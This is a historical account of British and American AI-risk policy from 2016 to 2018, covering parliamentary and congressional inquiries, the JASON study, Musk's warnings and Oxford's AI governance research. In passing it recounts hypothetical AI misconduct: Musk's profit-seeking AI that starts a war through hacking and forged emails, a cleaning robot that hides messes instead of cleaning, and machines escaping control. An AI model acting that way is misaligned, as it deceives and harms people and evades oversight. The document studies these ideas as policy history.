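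The committee made less use of Price's paper, citing it only in a footnote in the introduction to support the statement that nobody had yet developed general AI. It did not mention his proposal for a standing body under the chief scientific adviser in its discussion of governance.

### What the committee left out

The MPs quoted Cotton-Barratt several times, but seldom on the subject he had come to discuss. They cited his remark that nobody really knew how AlphaGo had beaten the best human player, and his support for "meaningful transparency" in machines' decisions. They also quoted him at length on the benefits and privacy risks of AI in health care. He had been answering a question about Google's access to records at a London hospital, and had told the MPs that he did not know the details and was not sure AI was involved. According to the notes of their visit to DeepMind, the company's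 kidney app did not use AI.

In their account of general AI, the MPs left out the survey dates and wrote only that people disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. The chapter on ethics and law does not discuss value alignment and omits his advice about rules that would still work after large gains in capability. Any department drafting rules for driverless cars could have followed that advice without funding or a new body.

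The committee addressed the long-term danger by quoting one sentence from the 2014 article, in which Hawking and his co-authors warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". The text credits "Professor Stephen Hawking and others", and only the footnote shows that one of the others, Stuart Russell, was an AI researcher. The report then moves directly to robots. Hawking's name was enough to get the warning into the introduction, but the MPs neither disputed it nor recommended anything because of it.

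The MPs' report did include some research on AI risk, in a passage about checking that systems work as intended. Like officials in Washington, the MPs found this work easier to use when it looked like ordinary engineering. They described a project by DeepMind and "academics at the University of Oxford" on a "kill switch", the subject that Bostrom called interruptibility in his letter to the White House. The Oxford academic was Stuart Armstrong of FHI, but the committee relied on a BBC news story and did not name him or the institute. It also cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that the White House had quoted.

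The committee took its working definition of AI from a submission by Transpolitica, a group of transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. It described AI as statistical tools and algorithms that form software specialising "in a single area or task", a clear wording that was useful to whoever was drafting the report. The submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran, 2016), also addressed the committee's questions about jobs and economic benefits. Few organisations in the inquiry had less conventional standing than Transpolitica, so the choice is a small piece of evidence against the view that only academic credentials counted.

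The definition also excluded general AI, since a machine that can do everything is not specialised in one task. This was reasonable because the MPs were describing AI "as it currently stands", but it meant that the danger Cotton-Barratt had discussed concerned a kind of AI the report's definition did not cover.

A change in who took part may have contributed to these omissions. Blackwood, who had asked about Musk and Hawking, left the chair in July. Five members approved the text on 13 September, with Tania Mathias presiding, and Stringer was not among them. In her comments to the press, as given in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Mathias began by saying that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*.

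### The government's reply

The Alan Turing Institute was the first to respond. On 21 October, nine days after the MPs published their report, its chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote to Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's new chair. According to Tech Monitor, he wrote that the institute would "very much welcome the opportunity" to lead the creation of the Commission if the recommendation went ahead. Metcalfe said he was pleased that the institute was ready. Tech Monitor called this a big step towards a British AI ethics board, and reported that the institute had agreed to work with the government. But Wilson had made his offer to a committee that had no power to create the Commission.

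The government replied on 16 January 2017 and did not set up the Commission. It said that the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, were already working on the subject. The academies had started this work without the government. On the day the MPs published their report, the Royal Society (2016) said that the two academies were conducting a "rapid review" of how the country should govern data and technologies such as machine learning.

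But the academies were studying a different problem. When the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's response, the review's leaders talked about sensitive data in phones, smart meters and toys. Peter Donnelly, who chaired the society's separate project on machine learning, said his group was looking at the next 5 to 10 years. Cotton-Barratt's survey averages put human-level AI 24 to 34 years away, so anyone studying only Donnelly's period, however thoroughly, would have had little reason to consider it.

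The government had responded to a proposal about AI by referring to the academies' review of data, which was published in June 2017. In *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee judged that the review had covered important principles of data protection but had not dealt with algorithms more generally.

The government did not single out the AI risk groups, since it also failed to meet a request from robotics researchers that had nothing to do with AI risk. In March 2015 a minister, Greg Clark, agreed in writing to set up a leadership council for robotics, an industry that ministers wanted to promote. An election followed, and the council still did not exist in 2016. When the MPs asked why, the government told them that "things have moved on".

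### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government changed course in November 2017, when it announced £9 million for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in a white paper on industrial strategy. The Centre, which the government called a "world-first advisory body", would review the existing rules and advise ministers on how to enable "ethical, safe and innovative uses of data including AI". The government also promised an industry-led AI Council and a government Office for AI, both meant to encourage research and the use of AI.

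In April 2018 the government announced an interim version of the Centre and a deal with the AI industry worth almost £1 billion. Ministers intended to give the permanent Centre a basis in law, which was more than the MPs had asked for in 2016. That legal basis would have made the Centre more similar to the authority that followed Warnock's inquiry than the Turing Institute's Commission would have been.

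With the Centre, the government belatedly adopted part of the MPs' recommendation. It had declined ten months earlier to create a national body to advise on the ethics and governance of AI. The Centre would do this, but data came first in its name and remit, and ministers wanted it to support innovation as well as consider risks. They did not ask it to advise on limits to AI's progress, the only part of the Commission's remit under which somebody might have examined a loss of control.

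The MPs did not ask for that either when they returned to the subject in May 2018, after the House of Lords had held its own AI inquiry. They called the Centre a welcome initiative and gave it a long list of work: biased training data, audits of algorithms, people's right to challenge a machine's decision, and the lessons of Cambridge Analytica, a company that had used Facebook data to target political messages. They also reused Transpolitica's definition of AI, but this time left out the words about a single task.

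The MPs gave the AI risk groups little credit in their account of the Centre's origins. They complained that more than two years had passed since the committee first called for an oversight body. The proposal for a Commission on AI was only 19 months old, so they must have been counting from the Council of Data Ethics, which the committee had recommended before it opened the AI inquiry and received the submission from FHI and its allies.

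## Congress, the governors and defence advisers, 2016–2018

On 30 November 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency, a Senate subcommittee held the first congressional hearing devoted entirely to AI. Obama's science staff had seven weeks left in office, and Trump then went almost two years without a science adviser. Anyone who wanted the American government to act on AI risk now had to persuade members of Congress, state governors or the Pentagon. These officials tended to associate the idea of AI risk with Musk.

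### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the hearing. His opening remarks, which appear in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, were mainly about economic growth and the danger of "ceding leadership" to China and Russia. He had invited five witnesses. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that four appeared: Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Nobody from FHI, CSER, MIRI or FLI was on the panel.

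Cruz brought up loss of control by mentioning Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He asked whether Musk was right to worry about "summoning the demon", the phrase Nicola Blackwood had used to open her hearing in London six months earlier. The witnesses saw no imminent threat, and Moore called current systems "idiot savants", but they all agreed that it was time to start thinking about the problem.

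Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", The Register reported in *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He told the senators it was more important to work on questions that people could already answer, and that doing so would help with later ones.

Greg Brockman's written evidence, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, was mild for a co-founder of OpenAI, which Musk and Altman had started partly because they feared what others might build. He introduced the two men as the organisation's chairs but did not warn that advanced AI might escape human control. He did write that the field was moving "from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", but by "general" he meant systems that could handle many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble, a much lower standard than matching a person at everything.

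Brockman argued for early work on safety by pointing to the internet, whose designers had added security as an afterthought, and companies were still being hacked as a result. He cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and asked the government to measure progress in AI, hold public contests and meet regularly with industry through Felten and Garris's subcommittee. He was mostly asking senators to support recommendations the White House had made in October, and the officials behind them were about to leave.

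Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt more directly with AI risk. He noted fears that smart systems might alter their own "operating parameters and machinery", and wrote that such concerns suggested directions for research, such as proving mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits or designing it to fail safely. The federal research plan had treated such concerns in much the same way. His recommendations to the senators covered research funding, government data, ethical guidelines, privacy and training for workers.

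### The JASON study

The Defense Department's research office commissioned a study of AI from JASON, an independent and traditionally secretive group of scientists who advise the American government. The report became public in January 2017. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON described claims of an existential threat from AI as "uninformed" and used Musk as its example.

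JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* described research on general AI as a small area in both researchers and money. The scientists thought it drew more attention from "futurists, science fiction writers, and the public" than its success warranted. They advised the Pentagon to keep its own spending on general AI "modest" and to put more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

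JASON also thought the word "autonomy" had confused the public. Its study, as quoted in a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, distinguished a machine that can set its own goals from one that follows complicated rules automatically. Existing weapons only followed rules, and JASON called them "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

The distinction is sound, but it does not address Bostrom's concern, since the robot that hides messes under the rug never chooses its own goal either. JASON also argued that general AI was a small field making little progress, which was a fair description of the people who used that label in 2017. But the general-purpose systems of the 2020s came from neural networks, which JASON regarded as the fastest-advancing area and wanted the Pentagon to fund. By 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, a research institute with close ties to the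 Pentagon, was telling senators that general AI posed five hard problems for national security.

JASON was much more worried about reliability. The scientists wrote that neural networks were "almost unknowably intricate" and failed in ways that people had little intuition for. They doubted that engineers could check such systems by the usual methods, and saw this as a possible obstacle to using them in lethal weapons. They wanted the Pentagon to help create a discipline of AI engineering, similar to the discipline of AI safety engineering that the AAAI had wanted. If JASON was right, there was also some reason to worry about more capable machines built in the same way, though JASON did not draw that conclusion.

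Academic credentials worked against concern about AI risk here. The members of JASON were eminent scientists, most of the people who briefed them were academics, and they set this expertise against the opinion of a businessman. Motherboard asked Tegmark, himself a respected physicist, to respond. He agreed that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term and turned to autonomous weapons.

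JASON advised the Defense Department to spend modestly on general AI. The department told Motherboard that it carefully considered all of the group's recommendations. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that JASON's reports did not set policy but were often influential.

### Musk's speech to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada questioned him for an hour, mostly about cars, energy and space. According to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, Sandoval grinned as he asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said robots would do everything better than people, but that this was not his main worry.

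Musk called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reported in *Fortune*. He said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed people but had never threatened civilisation. Governments could regulate those things after something went wrong, he argued, but with AI that would be too late. This was Bostrom's objection to learning from accidents. Musk also said that people should be really concerned and that he had access to the most advanced AI, a claim his audience had no way of checking.

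He also gave the example of an AI system given the task of making money from defence shares. It might use hacking, fake news and forged emails to start a war, because a war would raise the share price, even though nobody had ordered one. The example has the same logic as the cleaning robot, with much higher stakes, and it explained the danger better than his remark about demons had.

Musk wanted a regulator that could tell every company to "just pause and make sure this is safe". A company that paused alone would fall behind, and its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. A regulator could prevent this by stopping every company at once, but only if it had power over all the serious competitors. Few of the people listening could have ordered such a pause, because a governor's authority applies only within their state and the leading laboratories were mostly in California,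 with DeepMind in London.

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. He told Musk he was surprised to hear him propose rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Ducey and John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, pressed Musk for specifics, SBS News reported in *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* (2017). Musk answered that governments should first find out what AI researchers had achieved.

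Hickenlooper was the most impressed. He told NPR that he had thought about AI more than anything else he heard that weekend, and that it had felt like being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison. But the threats he described were weapons and somebody cutting off a city's electricity or water, which is closer to a cyberattack than to a machine escaping control. He suggested that governors from both parties work together on possible solutions.

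By August Musk was asking for less. On a Tesla earnings call, he said that the government should have "insight" into AI, which he distinguished from oversight, and could then decide what rules were needed. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). Since his earlier request, Zuckerberg had criticised him, and Musk had called Zuckerberg's understanding of AI "limited". The new request was close to the Obama White House's earlier recommendation that officials monitor progress in AI.

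AI researchers responding to Elon Musk's warning to U.S. governors mostly thought other problems deserved more concern. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected their replies for *Discover* magazine. Oren Etzioni called Musk's concern a distraction from jobs and weapons, and said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". But he wanted research on AI systems that would monitor other AI systems and help keep them within the law.

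Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, had surveyed 300 leading researchers, most of whom thought machines would take at least another 50 years to become as smart as people. He was confident that safety researchers would work out the safeguards by then. Walsh said this to reassure people, but it was also an argument for funding those researchers. Unlike Etzioni, he wanted immediate regulation of biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and companies' use of personal data.

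Yann LeCun told NPR that the desire to dominate came from testosterone, not intelligence, and that machines would have none. Musk's example required no such desire, only a system trying to make money.

No state created the regulator that Musk had described. California came closest to responding when its legislature passed a non-binding resolution in August 2018 endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles. These principles, which FLI had drawn up at a conference in January 2017, included planning against catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The resolution drew more on the principles than on Musk's speech, although Musk had endorsed them and funded much of FLI's early work.

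### The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act

On 12 December 2017 members of Congress from both parties introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill to create a federal committee that would advise the Secretary of Commerce on both general and narrow AI. Its definition of general AI was very similar to the one in the 2016 White House report, but also required the machine to match people's emotional and social behaviour.

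The bill then listed ten subjects for the committee's advice, starting with American competitiveness and including jobs, education, bias and rural communities. It listed a dozen more for study, including privacy and cost savings in government. Neither list mentioned loss of control, which the committee could have studied under a final item for "other matters", but only if enough of its 19 voting members had wanted to. The bill reserved seats for academics, industry, civil society and trade unions.

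The sponsors gave economic reasons for the bill. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, said it was "time to get proactive" about AI. Musk had also used the word "proactive" in July, but Delaney was talking about a technology he expected to reshape the economy as the steam engine had. The Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017) includes his remark and the other sponsors' comments on growth, workers and privacy. Congress never voted on the bill. ProPublica's *H.R.4625*, a record of the bill's progress, ends with a referral to a House subcommittee in May 2018.

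### The House hearings of 2018

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018 as chair of a House subcommittee on information technology. At the last, on 18 April, he listed the challenges as bias, privacy, ethics and the future of work, and said that American leadership was not guaranteed. One of his witnesses was Terah Lyons, who had helped run the White House inquiry and now led the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group.

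Robin Kelly, the senior Democrat, used research from Oxford and Cambridge but did not take up AI risk. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), she quoted an Oxford estimate, co-written by Michael Osborne, that automation put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk. She also quoted a warning about cyberattacks from a new report on malicious uses of AI. Researchers at FHI and CSER had led that report, but Kelly credited it to OpenAI, whose representative was at the hearing.

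That representative was Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who ran OpenAI's strategy and communications. Clark (2018) discussed safety briefly in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*. He wrote that AI systems could make mistakes that seemed "alien" to their developers, that these mistakes could cause accidents, and that further research might solve some of the problems. His three main subjects were ethical norms, the workforce and the measurement of AI.

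Clark argued that arms control could not work for AI, because the software spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers, but that norms could. He wanted researchers to consider, before releasing their work, how an attacker might use it, and he wanted developers everywhere to adopt safety techniques. He suggested measuring AI's safety and predictability through contests, and making a single agency responsible for tracking progress. He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995.

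Clark told members that he would end with OpenAI's Charter, published that month. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing general AI might become a race without time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with a responsible project that got close to general AI first. This was much closer to Musk's argument about shareholders than anything in the rest of his testimony.

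In June two House science subcommittees held a hearing that addressed general AI directly. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's charter for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), members wanted to understand how general AI differed from narrow AI and what research was under way to reach it. Brockman testified again and was more candid than in 2016. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI's mission concerned systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and named safety as one of its three areas of work. General AI had become a respectable subject for a hearing, but Congress passed no law on controlling it.

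### The National Security Commission on AI

The AI measure that Congress did pass was in the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. It created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 commissioners were to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security needs. Congress told them to examine American competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, other countries' progress, ethics and the risks of military AI, such as a conflict that escalates too quickly.

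The armed forces had already used narrow AI in operations in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Neither general AI nor superintelligence appears in the commission's mandate. But Congress asked the commissioners to consider how AI was evolving and how to manage it, and anyone worried about loss of control could have raised the subject as part of that work.

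Chien, Horvitz and Moore, three of the four witnesses from Cruz's hearing, became commissioners, as did Jason Matheny, the former FHI associate who had directed IARPA. Their scientific or government careers would have qualified them without any connection to AI risk.

### What Musk's fame achieved

Musk's fame brought AI risk to politicians who would never have read Bostrom. Hickenlooper said Musk held a room of governors silent, and a senator quoted one of Musk's remarks two years after he made it. No researcher at FHI or MIRI could have drawn that kind of attention. His fame also made the idea easier to dismiss. JASON could present it as a carmaker's opinion, without having to explain why Stuart Russell shared the concern.

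Musk's fame led to no traceable policy. Congress set up the commission to help the country compete, though it may resemble the "insight" he had requested. When two governors asked him for details, he had none to offer, whereas Altman had published a rough plan for inspections in 2015.

Musk's money had a more lasting effect than his speeches. He had helped to found and fund OpenAI, whose staff could testify as people who built AI, so neither Musk's critics nor JASON could easily dismiss them. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Clark testified to Congress for OpenAI in April, and Brockman did so in June. Their requests were cautious, mostly for measurement, research and dialogue.

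## Oxford's research programme on AI governance, 2015–2018

Musk could not tell the governors in July 2017 what an AI regulator should do, but he was already helping to fund researchers at FHI who were working on that question. FHI began as a group led by philosophers, and between 2015 and 2018 it added political scientists, a lawyer and technology policy specialists, who wrote about AI in terms officials were more likely to recognise.

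### A joint centre with Cambridge

The largest research grant FLI announced on 1 July 2015 went to a centre run jointly by FHI and CSER. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the grant at £1 million and named Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as funders. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists it as $1.5 million for Bostrom. Bostrom led the centre with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh had been FHI's administrator before he became CSER's first executive director.

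In their summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants committed the centre to developing policies for governments and companies to adopt. They argued that policy on nuclear fission had followed the technology, and that safety strategies for superintelligence had to be developed before anyone could build it because they might take decades to put in place.

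Bostrom and his colleagues also warned that unregulated AI development could be dangerous. A year later, he told the White House that regulating AI because of such concerns would be extremely premature. The two views were compatible if the centre's job was to design rules long before anyone needed them, but an official who read both documents might have wondered how to tell when regulation would no longer be premature.

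According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, the institute grew by a third that year, to about 24 people including associates and support staff, and raised £1.4 million in new pledges. It hired Miles Brundage, a technology policy specialist, as the joint centre's policy research fellow. Bostrom finished a paper on whether AI laboratories should publish their work openly, a question they soon faced in practice.

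The review is better evidence about staff than about influence. In it, FHI wrongly wrote that the British government had announced in January 2017 that it would create the standing Commission on AI recommended by MPs. The government's reply that month contained no such announcement. FHI also listed consultations with the prime minister's office, the Pentagon and others, but did not give names or say what they had discussed.

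### Allan Dafoe and the Governance of AI Program

Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale who studied why states go to war and why war has declined. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, he explained why he switched to AI. He had been interested in it since he was an undergraduate and had meant to work on it once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines could not beat people at Go. AlphaGo did so in 2016, and he contacted Bostrom.

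That year Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which soon had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. FHI also wrote that it was recruiting "a leading international relations specialist" from a top American university, who was almost certainly Dafoe. FHI evidently wanted Dafoe's credentials as well as Dafoe himself. It already had people who could argue that superintelligence was dangerous, but few who had studied how rival states behave.

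Dafoe took a sabbatical from Yale in 2017 to work with the group in Oxford. In the last quarter of that year, the Future of Humanity Institute announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The program would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but mainly study advanced systems that did not yet exist.

By the end of 2018 the programme called itself the Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Dafoe had told 80,000 Hours that almost a dozen people worked on the subject. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, who probably account for the difference.

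### A paper about superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released a working paper in December 2016 on "policy desiderata" (qualities worth having in a policy) for machine superintelligence. They listed the ways in which superintelligence would differ from the usual subjects of policy, and worked out which considerations would therefore deserve extra weight. For example, if superintelligence made humanity vastly richer, giving everyone a share would cost any one group relatively little, so the case for sharing widely would be stronger.

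The later version has "a vector field approach" in its title. A vector field is a map of arrows, and the paper was meant to show which way people should move from whatever political position they already held, without first getting them to agree on an ideal. This could help someone drafting the founding principles of a laboratory or a treaty. A minister in 2016 had no such principles to draft, and the paper contained no measure that a department could carry out.

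### A survey of 352 AI researchers

Officials could make more immediate use of a survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). It reported the views of people who had presented work at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The team wrote to all 1,634 of them in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. Dafoe was one of the paper's five authors. Katja Grace, who led the work, ran AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI.

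"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", a survey of AI researchers, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10 per cent chance within nine years. Asked about the long-term effect on humanity, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, and a 20 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Almost half wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one.

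In 2016 the AAAI spoke for most AI researchers without citing a survey, and Ryan Hagemann objected that nobody could quantify the risk. A survey of AI researchers now gave a median estimate of 5 percent. That is fifty times the one-in-a-thousand chance that would justify spending $10 million to prevent $10 billion of harm.

The number was still a guess, and the dates were less certain than the headline suggested. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a nearly identical question, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their answers put a 50 per cent chance 122 years away instead of 45. Researchers who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74. The respondents also did not share Bostrom's main worry about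 speed. Their median estimate was only a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of overtaking them.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that nobody should treat the survey as authoritative, because experts at building AI are not necessarily experts at forecasting it. He thought the averages were still a reasonable basis for taking the possibility seriously. A follow-up survey in late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put the 50 per cent date at 2060, and researchers whom the team had not approached before gave similar answers. This made it less likely that the first result depended on who happened to reply, but the profession could still be wrong. For example, the 2016 respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models were doing so by the end of 2022.

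### A report on China

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) examined China's AI ambitions, which already worried Congress. According to GovAI's summary, Ding compared China's AI strategy with its earlier science plans, examined its supplies of hardware, data and talented scientists, and built an index to measure any country's AI potential. Officials could use this analysis without having an opinion about superintelligence. Newspapers cited the paper widely, and Ding was invited to lecture to policy circles in Washington.

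A report like this could also do harm. Dafoe thought that talk of an arms race could help start one, since a government that believes its rival is racing may feel it has to race too. He pointed out that Vladimir Putin's remark about the leader in AI ruling the world came from a televised conversation with students about their science projects. Sandberg recalls that Ding's report debunked several misconceptions about competition between China and the United States. Ding and two colleagues made a similar argument in "Beyond the AI Arms Race", an article in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that American diplomats read.

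### The Malicious Use report

The programme's most widely noticed publication in 2018 barely covered superintelligence. It began with a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage chaired it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER describes the guests as experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. They heard talks on the first morning, then split into groups to imagine attacks and possible defences. The next day a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and practical.

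*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results a year later. Seven of its 26 authors gave FHI as an affiliation, four worked at CSER and three at OpenAI. The rest included two people from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank; two from Endgame, a cybersecurity company; and one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

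*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covered only deliberate harm, using technology that existed or was plausible within five years. An email tailored to one person is more likely to fool its target than a crude one sent to a million people, but it takes far longer to research and write. Software that could do this work would let a criminal send tailored emails to everyone. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to reduce the labour that existing attacks required, to make some new attacks possible, and to make attackers harder to identify. They considered attacks on computer systems, physical attacks such as those with drones, and political uses such as surveillance and propaganda by governments.

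"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) describes a fictional scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry and detonates it on recognising the minister's face. The robot does what its owner wants, so the danger is deliberate misuse rather than an accident like the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), where a cleaning robot hides messes instead of cleaning them up.

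They made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses of AI.
- AI researchers should take seriously the possibility that others will turn their work to harm, let this affect what they study, and warn people about harmful uses they can foresee.
- The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of such problems, such as computer security.
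- A wider range of experts and affected groups should join the discussion.

Only one of the recommendations in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is for governments, and it calls for cooperation with researchers rather than legislation. Brundage and colleagues present their bolder ideas as questions for further research: whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, whether companies should let customers use a system without giving them its code, and whether anyone could monitor the hardware, data and skilled people that AI depends on.

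Several ideas in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* would also help against a machine that escaped control. Monitoring hardware is one way to carry out Altman's 2015 proposal that regulators look for groups training a superhuman system. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also asks whether engineers could prove that a system's goals would stay the same when an attacker tried to change them, which is close to the guarantees that MIRI wanted. Its conclusion briefly discusses very capable future systems that anyone could take over and direct to new ends, but the rest of the report is useful even to readers who do not care about superintelligence.

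### Why officials found misuse easier to discuss

Officials had already shown more interest in security threats than in a takeover by machines. Obama had ranked cyberattacks higher in his WIRED interview, and John Hickenlooper had responded to Musk's warning by talking about attacks on a city's utilities.

Governments have departments, budgets and laws for dealing with hackers, terrorists and propaganda, so a civil servant who read *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* could work out whom to send it to. Nobody in government was responsible for superintelligence. The report's evidence was also easier to check. Brundage and colleagues could cite hackers who had taken control of a Jeep on a highway, whereas Bostrom had to ask his readers to reason about a machine that nobody had built. The report looked only about five years ahead, and a minister might still be in office by then.

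*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not cover accidents. It also excluded the possibility that companies racing each other would neglect safety, which it called real and urgent but outside its scope. An official could therefore accept the whole report and still believe that AI would never escape human control.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was cited by policymakers, but they do not seem to have adopted much from it. In its statement of CSER's achievements, the University of Cambridge names two official documents that cite the report: the 2018 report of the House of Lords committee on AI (footnote 9) and a paper on AI standards from a programme run by the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency (footnote 3). Representative Robin Kelly also quoted it at a congressional hearing in April 2018. The university does not mention any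 government that acted on the report's recommendations.

The best example of a company adopting the recommendations in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is OpenAI. In early 2019 it delayed publishing some of its research because it feared misuse, and Cambridge credits the report for this. But three OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, co-wrote the report, and they may have brought the idea to the workshop instead of learning it there.

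Each institution emphasised its own part in writing the report. GovAI wrote that it and FHI had "incubated and largely prepared" the report, Cambridge listed it among CSER's research, and Kelly attributed it to OpenAI.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe kept advanced AI at the centre of what he wrote for other researchers. He finished a first draft of his agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. In its abstract, Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, wrote that experts expected superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within the coming decades. He told 80,000 Hours that he divided the field into three parts:

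| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The technical landscape | How fast AI is progressing, what advanced AI would be able to do, and how hard it would be to make safe |
| AI politics | What companies, governments and the public want, what they can do, and how they might avoid dangerous conflict |
| AI governance | Which institutions and values people should choose if they manage to cooperate |

The order matters because each part depends on the one before. If safety turned out to require little money or effort, for example, competition between states would be less dangerous, and there would be less for a treaty to address. The abstract of Dafoe's talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, says that solutions are needed by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

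The agenda listed questions and answered hardly any of them, so it was less useful to policymakers than to doctoral students looking for a topic. Dafoe wanted such students, and advised them to present AI as a case of something political scientists already studied, such as technology with both civilian and military uses. He had found professors at Oxford and Yale who would supervise this work if students "get the framing right". The Malicious Use report had won over officials in much the same way.

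He made a similar argument to sceptics. Even if progress in AI stopped, he said, existing technology might cause mass unemployment, make total surveillance possible, or help countries find each other's nuclear missile submarines. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still support the programme for these reasons.

### Where the staff came from

Updates from the Future of Humanity Institute give some of the researchers' degrees and posts, and also record their contacts with effective altruist organisations.

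| Person | University training or post | Known links to effective altruism by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Assistant professor of political science, Yale | Spoke and recruited at its conferences after he began working with FHI |
| Miles Brundage | Doctoral student, Arizona State University | Wrote a career guide for 80,000 Hours; spoke at a conference |
| Carrick Flynn | Law degree, Yale | Wrote advice on AI policy careers that 80,000 Hours recommended |
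| Jade Leung | Doctoral student in international relations, Oxford | None in FHI's updates |
| Baobao Zhang | Doctoral student in political science, Yale | None in FHI's updates |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Researcher, FHI | Had worked on the Global Priorities Project, which the Centre for Effective Altruism helped to run |

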